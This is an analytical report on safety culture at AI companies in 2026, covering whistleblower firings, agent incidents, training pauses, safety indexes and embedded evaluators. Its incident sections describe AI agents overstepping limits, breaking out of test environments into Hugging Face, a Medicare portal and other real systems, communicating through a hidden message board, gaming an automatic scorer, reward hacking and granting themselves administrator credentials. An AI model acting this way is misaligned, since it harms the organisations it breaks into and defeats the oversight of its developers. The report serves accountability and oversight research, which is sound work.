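| Balesni | OpenAI's leaders cited his disappearing messages as a reason, and he never shared secrets | Nobody had approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
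| Wang | OpenAI said she had repeatedly opened an executive's e-mail; she says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked | It had no problem with the access itself |

OpenAI says it fired the three safety team members for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising concerns. It says it found a pattern of misconduct but hasn't disclosed the specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). All three, and Greenblatt, deny being the source of the leak. Korbak and colleagues add that the article damaged their efforts to get rival companies to agree on limits.

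OpenAI had reasons to worry about leaks. A rival could learn secrets such as its model designs in one conversation, and weeks earlier police had arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Disappearing messages also prevent an investigator from confirming that nothing leaked. But Korbak is right to call them a basic security practice, because they protect a conversation from anyone who steals the phone.

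The dispute was hard to avoid because the safety concern involved a secret design. Whether anyone can read a model's reasoning depends partly on that design, so it is hard to discuss one without the other. Anthropic faced the same difficulty that fall when it gave METR staff "employee-like access" that excluded model architectures.

Judged by its actions, OpenAI punished three messengers, but its motives are not known. Its research leaders said they agreed that keeping models' reasoning readable requires "an industrywide commitment, including from OpenAI". OpenAI also announced in October that it had run a pilot placing METR and Redwood researchers inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

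The effect on the people who stayed may matter more than OpenAI's true motive for the firings. Korbak says former colleagues tell him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. He isn't a neutral witness, but Westrum would predict this fear. Employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't tell which conversations are still safe, so the cautious ones will avoid them all. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three asked for written rules on how staff may work with outside researchers. OpenAI could provide those rules even if it was right to fire them.

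### The concerns that nobody hears about

The press rarely reports cases in which an employee finds a fault, her manager delays the release and engineers fix it. The public record therefore leaves out most of what would count as generative behavior.

The number of public cases at a company depends on how many concerns staff raise, how many remain unsettled and how many of the people who raised those are willing to speak publicly. Suppose 100 people at each of two companies each raise a serious concern in a year. At the first, managers settle 95 of the concerns, and two of the other five people go public. At the second, managers settle only 20, but the other 80 people fear for their jobs and shares, so only two go public. An outsider who sees two cases at each company might think them equally bad.

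OpenAI accounts for most of the well-known cases. It may well have treated messengers worse than its rivals did, but reporters also watch it more closely, and since 2024 its former employees have been freer to talk. The Center for AI Safety argues in its newsletter *AISN #86* that researchers hold back from criticizing Anthropic for fear of losing funding or career opportunities. The center was campaigning against Anthropic at the time, and its president is Kim, who is suing xAI. Even so, its argument is another reason to treat a lack of public complaints at other companies as weak evidence that they handle concerns well.

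Concerns that managers listened to sometimes become public only by accident. Balesni was able to discuss his proposal with a director and a senior executive, but the public knows this only because OpenAI later fired him and he described it. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that objections from staff often work, because companies fear losing talented people who conclude that their employer is in the wrong. If so, many objections succeeded in meetings that nobody has described publicly.

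A company could fill part of this gap without revealing any secrets. SB 53 already requires large developers to give their directors regular reports on the concerns that staff raise through the anonymous channel. A company could publish how many concerns were raised, how many changed a decision, and how many of the people who identified themselves still worked there a year later. The first number would be as ambiguous as the nurses' error reports, but poor results on the other two would be harder to explain away.

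## How AI companies handled the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, several companies' AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) got into outside organizations' systems without permission, mostly during tests of the agents' hacking skills. These incidents are easier to compare than the disputes over departing employees, because several companies faced similar bad news within a few months and two of them published fairly detailed timelines.

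Westrum's six responses to a sign of trouble are suppression, encapsulation, public relations, the local fix, the global fix and inquiry. Outsiders can seldom see a company's motives, so it is safer to classify a response by what the company did. Classifying each stage separately also helps, since a company can handle a warning badly in June and well in August.

### What OpenAI knew before July 20

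The Hugging Face attack began with ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems OpenAI was using to test its models. The agents were supposed to work offline and separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

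People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The July 17 message comes from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
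|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to |
| June 27 | Staff on call traced an alert to the message board and decided that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, the security team rebuilt the affected service, and tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | The agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't know |
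| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and published the fact |

OpenAI's response on July 5 was a local fix. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the agents' messages, but by July 8 the agents had a new message board. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the board or what it meant. Anyone who knew about it and about what the other team had seen in May would have had a reason to keep the tests switched off.

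Based only on where the information went, this could count as encapsulation, but OpenAI's account gives no sign that anybody tried to contain it. OpenAI hasn't explained why the sighting in May went no further, and wrote in August that it was still reviewing how staff had detected and responded to the problem. If the team told a manager who did nothing, OpenAI neglected a messenger. If the team thought the sighting too minor to mention, a promise not to punish them wouldn't have helped, because they didn't know they had anything to report.

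The decision of June 27 looks bad now, but judging it fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had been false alarms. OpenAI had also built software that checks models' written reasoning for misbehavior, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### After OpenAI knew

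According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned of its part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI went public within about a day.

OpenAI's first statement contains a good deal of public relations. OpenAI (2026) announced that the two companies would "partner to address security incident" and invited other defenders to apply for access to its models. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* cites Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, who thought the companies seemed to blame the model.

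On July 28 OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In August Axios, citing the company's technical report, said that a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, had created an administrator credential for itself in a separate test on July 19. Both statements can be true, and on July 28 OpenAI may not have known about the July 19 event. But a customer who read only the July statement would have been more reassured than the full story justified.

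The measures OpenAI announced on August 26 are closer to a global fix. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools, not only in the kind of test that went wrong. It is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At Thiokol in 1986 and in the Starliner program in 2024, engineers felt they had to prove that something was unsafe. OpenAI's rule, at least on paper, requires proof from whoever wants to continue. A rule like this might have stopped the test on June 27 if somebody had classed the alert as severe.

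OpenAI also looked for causes in its own training, which counts as inquiry. It found a training run in which agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings and sometimes earned rewards for it, so the training may have taught them the behavior. OpenAI also admitted fault, though its wording varied. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have".

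### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research work in its offices for six days. They received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

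METR and Redwood's work changed the explanation of the attack. In July OpenAI had said that the agents were looking for the test's solutions, but METR and Redwood found that they could produce the answers within hours of starting the board. After that, the agents spent most of their effort trying to make the answers look honestly earned to the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were worried about. An investigation that can overturn the company's first account is fairly strong evidence of inquiry.

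However, OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the sighting in late May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also excluded its own investigation and planned remedies. The investigators therefore studied how the agents passed information to one another. Communication among OpenAI's staff matters more for applying Westrum's types, but the only evidence on it is OpenAI's own account.

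OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the report, apart from the general terms of the engagement. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR admits in a footnote that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its findings. Most outside evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill probably face the same pressure, and METR deserves credit for disclosing it.

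Forlini also noted that OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it had given the agents, and that its report had less technical evidence than the one Hugging Face had released in July. Security advisers interviewed for IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) thought OpenAI's report left broader questions about standards and governance unanswered. After July 20, OpenAI made a global fix and held a real inquiry into its models, but its inquiry into the company itself was much less thorough.

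### Anthropic searches its old tests

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching 141,006 old test runs for similar cases and stopped all its hacking tests, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By July 24 it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. On July 27 it notified the three organizations its Claude models had broken into, and it published the report on July 30.

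All three incidents happened in tests set up with an outside firm, Irregular. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and carried on after recognizing that the company was real. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. In the third, the model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

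Searching every old run for a fault found elsewhere is a global fix, much like Sturdy hospital's rereading of its old biopsies. It also shows the value of a warning that crosses company lines, of the kind airlines didn't get before the Roselawn crash. OpenAI published its embarrassment, and within a week two organizations learned from Anthropic of break-ins that they had not detected. (Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on July 30.)

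Anthropic's critics can object that it found the incidents only after being prompted to look. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out in a follow-up letter to the company that the April incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its systems would "ever have caught these incidents on their own". Anthropic largely concedes this. It had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, after the tests had run, and a fuller review or a check of the internet connection could have exposed the problem earlier.

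Anthropic's explanation became less flattering over the summer. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behavior matches what people want. It also listed several differences between its case and OpenAI's, nearly all in its own favor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, added two alignment failures: the models had reasoned their way around evidence that the targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present."

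A company that only wanted to reassure people would have little reason to revise its account in that direction, so the revision is good evidence of inquiry. Anthropic also tested a possible cause by training a model on 80 real training tasks that invited cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. This supports the idea that rewarding cheating leads to worse behavior, though the simulations can't show that such rewards caused the incidents in April and after.

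The August post also admits a smaller mistake that is close to Westrum's subject. Automated monitors had flagged some training tasks as flawed, and Anthropic's human reviewers had wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms. OpenAI's staff made much the same mistake on June 27, when they had the right alert and let the work continue.

Anthropic had not found everything by July 30. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters. The company said it was arranging a review by METR, with access to all the records, which would let outsiders check its count.

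### The Medicare portal, Meta and Google

OpenAI's agents also reached a Medicare portal without authorization in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on September 10. In October the company called its response "not good enough".

| Case | When it happened | When the company found out | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 21 |
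| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | July 24 | July 27 |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | June | August | September 10 |

The delay over Medicare was therefore between ten days and six weeks. This case reveals more about OpenAI than the Hugging Face one, because Hugging Face had already announced its break-in, while nobody outside OpenAI seems to have been pressing it about Medicare. OpenAI told the government two weeks after publishing its promise to escalate concerns faster. During the delay its response looks like encapsulation, since people who needed the news did not get it. The later admission counts in OpenAI's favor, as does the possibility that it spent part of the time establishing what had happened, though it had told Hugging Face long before it finished investigating that attack.

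Meta and Google gave much less information to judge them by. Meta said in August that its models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Without dates or notices to those affected, that statement could count as anything from public relations to a global fix. In September, Google confirmed an incident, but only after a press report. That order of events best fits encapsulation, but the evidence is weak because Google could have told the affected parties privately long before the report.

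Other cases may never have become public. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

### Candor under legal pressure

A company may disclose bad news because it expects that others will if it doesn't. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident in the week of the company's August report, and attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve documents. A lawyer could have advised OpenAI to publish a full account before investigators produced a more damaging one.

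The dates count partly against this explanation. OpenAI disclosed its part in July, weeks before the subpoena, and by July 29 it had promised a technical report and an outside assessment. But it could hardly have stayed silent, because Hugging Face had announced the attack, was reconstructing it and had evidence from its own servers. Legal pressure can also make companies say less, since anything they admit may be used against them in court.

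Anthropic had more room to keep quiet, because the organizations it reached had noticed nothing. Its disclosure is therefore better evidence of openness, though once OpenAI had spoken, reporters and legislators were bound to ask every rival whether it had the same problem. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledged OpenAI's investigation and its changes but thought they seemed "the least that the company can do". (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

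A company's reason for being candid matters more to anyone trying to predict the next case than to the organizations that were hacked. If companies are candid only when a victim or a prosecutor already has the evidence, they will not disclose faults that leave no trace outside the company.

### Bad news that stopped work

A stopped project is harder to fake than a frank blog post, because the company loses time that rivals can use. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had become the second leading laboratory to reveal a pause in training, after OpenAI. The companies had stopped several kinds of work that year.

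| When | Company | What it stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | It threw away three days of training on one model | The model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training tasks, for about a month | Faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could fix them |
| July and August | Anthropic | Hacking tests, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks | The break-ins |
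| August | OpenAI | Part of the training of models meant for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities |
| September | OpenAI | Most training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | New incidents with its agents |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope |

The August pauses are the weakest evidence of generative culture. NASA also stopped flying shuttles after Challenger and Columbia, but those pauses don't show that it had listened to its engineers. After a public disaster, outsiders demand a pause and managers can explain the delay to customers. Still, OpenAI moved staff to safety work, at what it calls "significant cost", and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its report on August 26.

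News accounts differ on what caused the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got around internet restrictions during training on September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to the discovery that agents had probed US government websites. If the Press Trust of India is right, OpenAI broadly paused within days of a warning. That would be a large change from late May, when agents also reached the internet without permission but the tests continued for almost two months.

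Anthropic's stoppages in February and April came before any of the break-ins were known, so they were not a response to scandal or subpoenas. In April it froze changes to its training tasks, rebuilt its review process, and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks in use. Westrum would call this a global fix. It was evidently incomplete, since some flawed tasks got through afterward, and it did not cover the hacking tests run with outside partners. Anthropic described both episodes in its post of August 31, when it had a strong incentive to show that it had been careful, and outsiders have no other source for the details.

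GPT-6.1 Astra may be the best single example of a finding reaching someone who could act on it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI's own tests found the problem and that the company gave up a planned release before any customer had used the model. OpenAI was under such scrutiny by then that releasing a model with this particular fault would also have been unusually risky for its business. It is unclear from the report who raised the finding, whether anyone argued for releasing the model anyway, or how long the decision took.

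## Where public evidence places each frontier AI developer

Anyone filling in Westrum's table for an AI company from outside should decide beforehand what would count as evidence for each entry. Otherwise, people who distrust the company will tend to find what they expected. As with the agent incidents, the entries below describe what people do, not why they do it.

| Row | Evidence of the pathological type | Evidence of the bureaucratic type | Evidence of the generative type |
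|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Managers use information against rivals inside the company | A finding waits because it doesn't fit a form or channel | Leaders give up time or revenue for the stated mission |
| Cooperation | Teams hide data from one another | Teams help when a manager arranges it | Teams lend people and data quickly |
| Messengers | Managers fire, demote or threaten them | Managers listen and nothing happens | Managers teach staff what to report and tell them the outcome |
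| Responsibilities | People deny knowing about a shared problem | People look after only their own part | Someone acts on a fault outside their own job |
| Bridging | Managers stop contacts between teams | Contacts need permission | Staff take a finding straight to another team |
| Failure | The company blames one person | The inquiry ends with who broke which rule | The inquiry changes other systems with the same fault |
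| Novelty | A leader blocks the idea | The idea waits for approval | Somebody tries it soon |

Contracts, policies and other documents are the best evidence of what a company demands of its staff, but they don't show whether anyone complies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says managers should "listen thoughtfully" and escalate problems promptly, but any company could publish the same policy whether or not its managers followed it. Sworn testimony is strong evidence because witnesses can go to prison for lying, though it covers only what lawyers ask. Named former employees saw things for themselves, but many hold shares in the company or have a quarrel with it. Unnamed sources can reveal things nobody would say under their own name, but readers can't judge their motives. A company's own statement is stronger evidence when it admits something embarrassing than when it praises the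 company.

In November 2026 the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture inside OpenAI that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. It also alleged that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference matters for Westrum's typology, because a company can ignore a warning only if somebody gave one. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, a report by The Vanguard USA (2026), notes that no court has tested the allegations, and quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. If the case goes far enough, internal messages and sworn answers could show whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them.

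In the placements below, medium confidence means that at least two independent kinds of evidence from 2023 or later agree, and low confidence means we have only one. A cell stays blank if all we have is a written policy, a company's praise of itself or an outsider's impression. High confidence would require an inspection by outsiders who could question any employee, and no company has had one.

### Ordinary days at the companies

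Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) is the most detailed public account of ordinary work at one of these companies. French-Owen, an engineer, spent a little over a year there and helped launch Codex, the company's coding agent. Much of what he describes is generative. People started projects without asking permission, and three or four prototypes of Codex were circulating before the company chose to launch one. When his team needed experienced engineers to meet the launch date, it asked ChatGPT's managers and had two the next day. Executives regularly joined discussions on Slack, the messaging service where nearly all of OpenAI's work took place.

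Other parts of the account fit the bureaucratic type better. OpenAI had several Slack workspaces with different permissions, and French-Owen regularly read news about the company in the press before anyone had announced it internally. Researchers chose their own problems, so a problem that seemed boring or already solved probably went unworked on. The main shared program behind the products became "a bit of a dumping ground". Reading the logs of routine tests is about as boring as work gets, and a company like this may have trouble finding people who feel responsible for it. (That is a guess, but it would help explain why a sighting of misbehaving agents went nowhere in May 2026.)

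He also found more people working on safety than critics seemed to assume, mostly on practical risks such as self-harm, abuse and biological weapons. However, he was launching a product and liked his colleagues, and he never describes anyone bringing bad news. Borrowing two engineers overnight for a launch doesn't show how quickly someone could get a launch postponed.

Accounts of Anthropic come mostly from its leaders and admirers. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that every two weeks he speaks to the whole company for an hour from a document of three or four pages, and that he answers employees' questions on Slack. This shows that leaders share information with staff. Staff can evidently send questions up, but we don't know what happens to the awkward ones. Willison lists a culture of working "(internally) in public" as key to the company's success. In an enthusiastic essay about the company,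 *The Anthropic Hive Mind*, the engineer Steve Yegge calls his own observations "just hunches" and asks readers not to make too much of them.

In a less flattering summary of that essay, rlsutter writes in *The hive mind has a scaling ceiling* that Yegge describes a company that gently ejects people who don't behave like happy worker bees. Anthropic also selects for fit when hiring. Its president, Daniela Amodei, has said it has held a culture interview "since day one", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Hiring people who believe in the mission should help employees cooperate, but it may also leave out those most likely to argue that a project should stop.

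Fortune's *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees' work a 'lonely experience'* (2026) points to a less obvious problem. If engineers ask an AI tool the questions they used to ask colleagues, they will hear fewer passing remarks about faults.

Google is harder to observe. The journalist Rowland Manthorpe has talked to more technical staff at Anthropic in a few months than in years through official channels at Google, though he concedes in *Notes on Anthropic* that Google may simply have press officers to talk to journalists.

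For information flow, the authority of a company's safety staff matters more than their number, though commentators often judge companies by the number. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimates that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run its Preparedness team. Goryachev (2026), a blogger relaying the Financial Times, reports that the team was gone about five months later, but OpenAI says it did not disband the team. Either way, staff used to taking worries about catastrophic risk to one person would have had to find out whom to tell next.

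### The AI Safety Index

The most systematic comparison of these companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Up to June 3, the institute collected documents, press reports and companies' answers to a questionnaire, which it sorted under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. The last column below gives a separate score out of 10 for the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy.

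| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | D- | F | 0.0 |
| xAI | F | F | 1.0 |

The experts' comments on authority are more relevant to Westrum's types than the overall grade, which covers much that the types don't, including benchmark results, watermarks and whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The experts wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement, and they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

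The whistleblowing score comes from 29 items, which are more informative individually than their average. OpenAI got full marks, and Anthropic zero, for acknowledging a report within seven days and for telling the reporter what had happened within three months. Anthropic got full marks, and OpenAI zero, for letting an anonymous reporter exchange messages with the investigators. All nine companies in the index scored zero on measuring whether their whistleblowing systems work.

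Meta was the only company to get any credit for training its staff to use the system, which sounds like Westrum's generative type, where messengers are trained. But according to the same index, Meta undermines its policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A company's policy alone is therefore a poor basis for filling in the row on messengers.

The Future of Life Institute gave zero wherever it had no information, so its scores partly measure how willing companies were to answer its questions. Google DeepMind publishes no whistleblowing policy, but it described one in the institute's questionnaire and scored almost as high as Anthropic. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, skipped the whistleblowing questions and scored zero, though it may have a system that works.

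Another indicator assesses whether staff dare to report concerns. By its standard, an exemplary company would have an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Up to 30 percent could still be afraid, and they may be the ones with something to report. The standard also treats a lack of leaks as a good sign, but fear could keep staff from leaking. The institute acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure.

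### The placements

| Row | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Generative (low) | Generative (low) | | | | |
| Cooperation | Generative (low) | | | | | |
| Messengers | Pathological to bureaucratic (medium) | Bureaucratic or generative (low) | | Pathological (low) | Pathological (low) | |
| Responsibilities | Bureaucratic (low) | | | | | |
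| Bridging | Bureaucratic (medium) | Bureaucratic for training methods (low) | | | | |
| Failure | Bureaucratic to generative (medium) | Generative (low) | Bureaucratic (low) | | | |
| Novelty | Generative (low) | | | | | |

OpenAI's entries don't all fit one type. On this evidence, it shares ideas well but warnings much less well. Its orientation is to performance, in Westrum's terms, because it works single-mindedly on shipping products, though this may surprise people who agree with the attorney general. The entry for messengers depends on the old contracts that threatened people's shares and on firings. Nobody disputes the firings, only the reasons for them. For bridging, unnamed insiders' descriptions of the secret "tents" agree with what French-Owen wrote about permissions. On failure, METR and Redwood could check OpenAI's account of its agents but not its account of its staff.

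Anthropic's generative rating for its response to failure rests on its search of old test runs and its increasingly unflattering explanation of what it found. Confidence is low because nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic itself. Its rating for orientation relies on Jacob Coxon, who said when he resigned that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but he had worked there for only four months. No one is known to have suffered for bringing Anthropic's managers bad news, but that would be true whether the company neglects such messengers, as bureaucratic organizations do, or trains them, as generative ones do.

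The table's three remaining American entries rest on little evidence. Google's depends on its having confirmed an incident only after a press report, xAI's on one engineer's lawsuit, and Meta's on the index's summary, which covers the whole company and may not describe its AI teams. Google's firing of its ethics researchers in 2020 and 2021 is too old to count. There is even less public evidence about Chinese developers. Alibaba's code of ethics forbids retaliation, but a policy does not show what happens in practice, and the column for Z.ai is empty.

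### Why this is not a ranking

Two-thirds of the cells are blank, and half of the filled ones belong to OpenAI, whose former employees talk the most. OpenAI has the most unfavorable entries of the six developers, but this may only be because it is the best observed. The table doesn't show whether Google DeepMind handles messengers better or worse than OpenAI.

A single column also hides differences inside a company. French-Owen wrote that there was no single OpenAI experience, since some teams sprinted all the time and others watched over long training runs. He worked on one of the sprinting teams, and the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired worked in another part of the company, so his account and theirs can both be accurate.

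These companies also change so quickly that evidence about them soon goes out of date. During French-Owen's first year at OpenAI, the company tripled to more than 3,000 people, and by the end of that year he had been there longer than about 70 percent of them. His essay therefore describes an organization that most of its present staff may never have known. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between two editions of the index, and evidence collection for the latest edition ended five weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

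### A better measurement

An outside auditor could learn much more by asking everyone at a company DORA's six questions. The auditor, not the company, would hold the answers and report each team's score on each statement. Suppose ten teams of 12 people rate the statement that nobody punishes people who bring bad news. Nine teams average 6 out of 7, and the team training the largest model averages 2. The company's average is 5.6, which looks healthy even though the team with the most dangerous news is afraid to report it.

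Reporting results by team makes it easier to guess who said what, so the auditor would have to combine very small teams with neighboring ones. The auditor should also publish how many people on each team refused to answer, because frightened people may refuse rather than answer dishonestly. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI fired, wrote that former colleagues worry the company will search their personal phones for messages, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes his description. People with that worry will not trust a survey link on a work laptop.

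DORA's questions measure what people think happens to bad news. A tracer test would follow the news itself. The auditor would pick, say, 20 safety findings from the past six months, such as failed tests or alerts from a monitor, and note four times for each:

- when somebody first noticed the problem
- when the first person outside that team heard of it
- when it reached someone who could stop the work
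- when that person decided what to do

An auditor who measures how long findings take to reach a decision-maker should report how many never arrive as well as the median time. If 14 findings arrived within a day, four took two weeks and two never arrived, the median would still be under a day. The public record already allows one crude measurement of this kind. A team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board in late May, and the leaders who dealt with an outage on July 5, about five weeks later, still didn't know about the board.

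A tracer can't follow a finding that nobody wrote down. The auditor could get around this by having a tester raise a harmless but realistic problem, with one director's knowledge, and watching where it goes. Companies already test staff with fake phishing e-mails in a similar way. But each planted problem wastes people's time, and staff who discover the trick may treat the next real warning as another drill, so auditors should do this rarely.

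### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, are best placed to take these measurements. In September 2026 Amodei promised to have them at Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself, which is nearly an argument for studying culture.

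| Evaluator | Company | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess the company's risks | Employee-like access, without model architectures |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Examine safety practices | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
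| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within agreed access |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study the inside of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), looks the more promising for studying information flow. Anthropic has said that embedded evaluators may speak with staff, and METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes interviewing employees, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is in a weaker position to report bad news because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic told reporters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators, but not by those it has worked with before, according to Reuters'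 *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

OpenAI named its four evaluators on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved. OpenAI answered that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026) is glad the program exists and thinks OpenAI chose good people, but he concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it falls short of what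 Altman promised.

An anonymous survey would be difficult under these terms. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI could hardly confirm that 18 people on one team are afraid without finding out who they are. Survey results might count as independent evidence, but nobody has said so. Reuters also reported in October that the companies were discussing having their own employees observe the evaluators, which would likely discourage frank answers.

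A tracer test is more feasible, because evaluators could start with their own findings. When Apollo Research finds a problem in a model, it can record the day it told its contact at OpenAI and the day someone with the power to pause training replied. Those dates reveal no training secrets, and Apollo would not need OpenAI to confirm them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so it might be able to publish the interval even if OpenAI redacted the finding. The result would probably make OpenAI look more responsive than it is, since a problem raised by a visiting evaluator is likely to reach decision-makers faster than one raised by a new employee.
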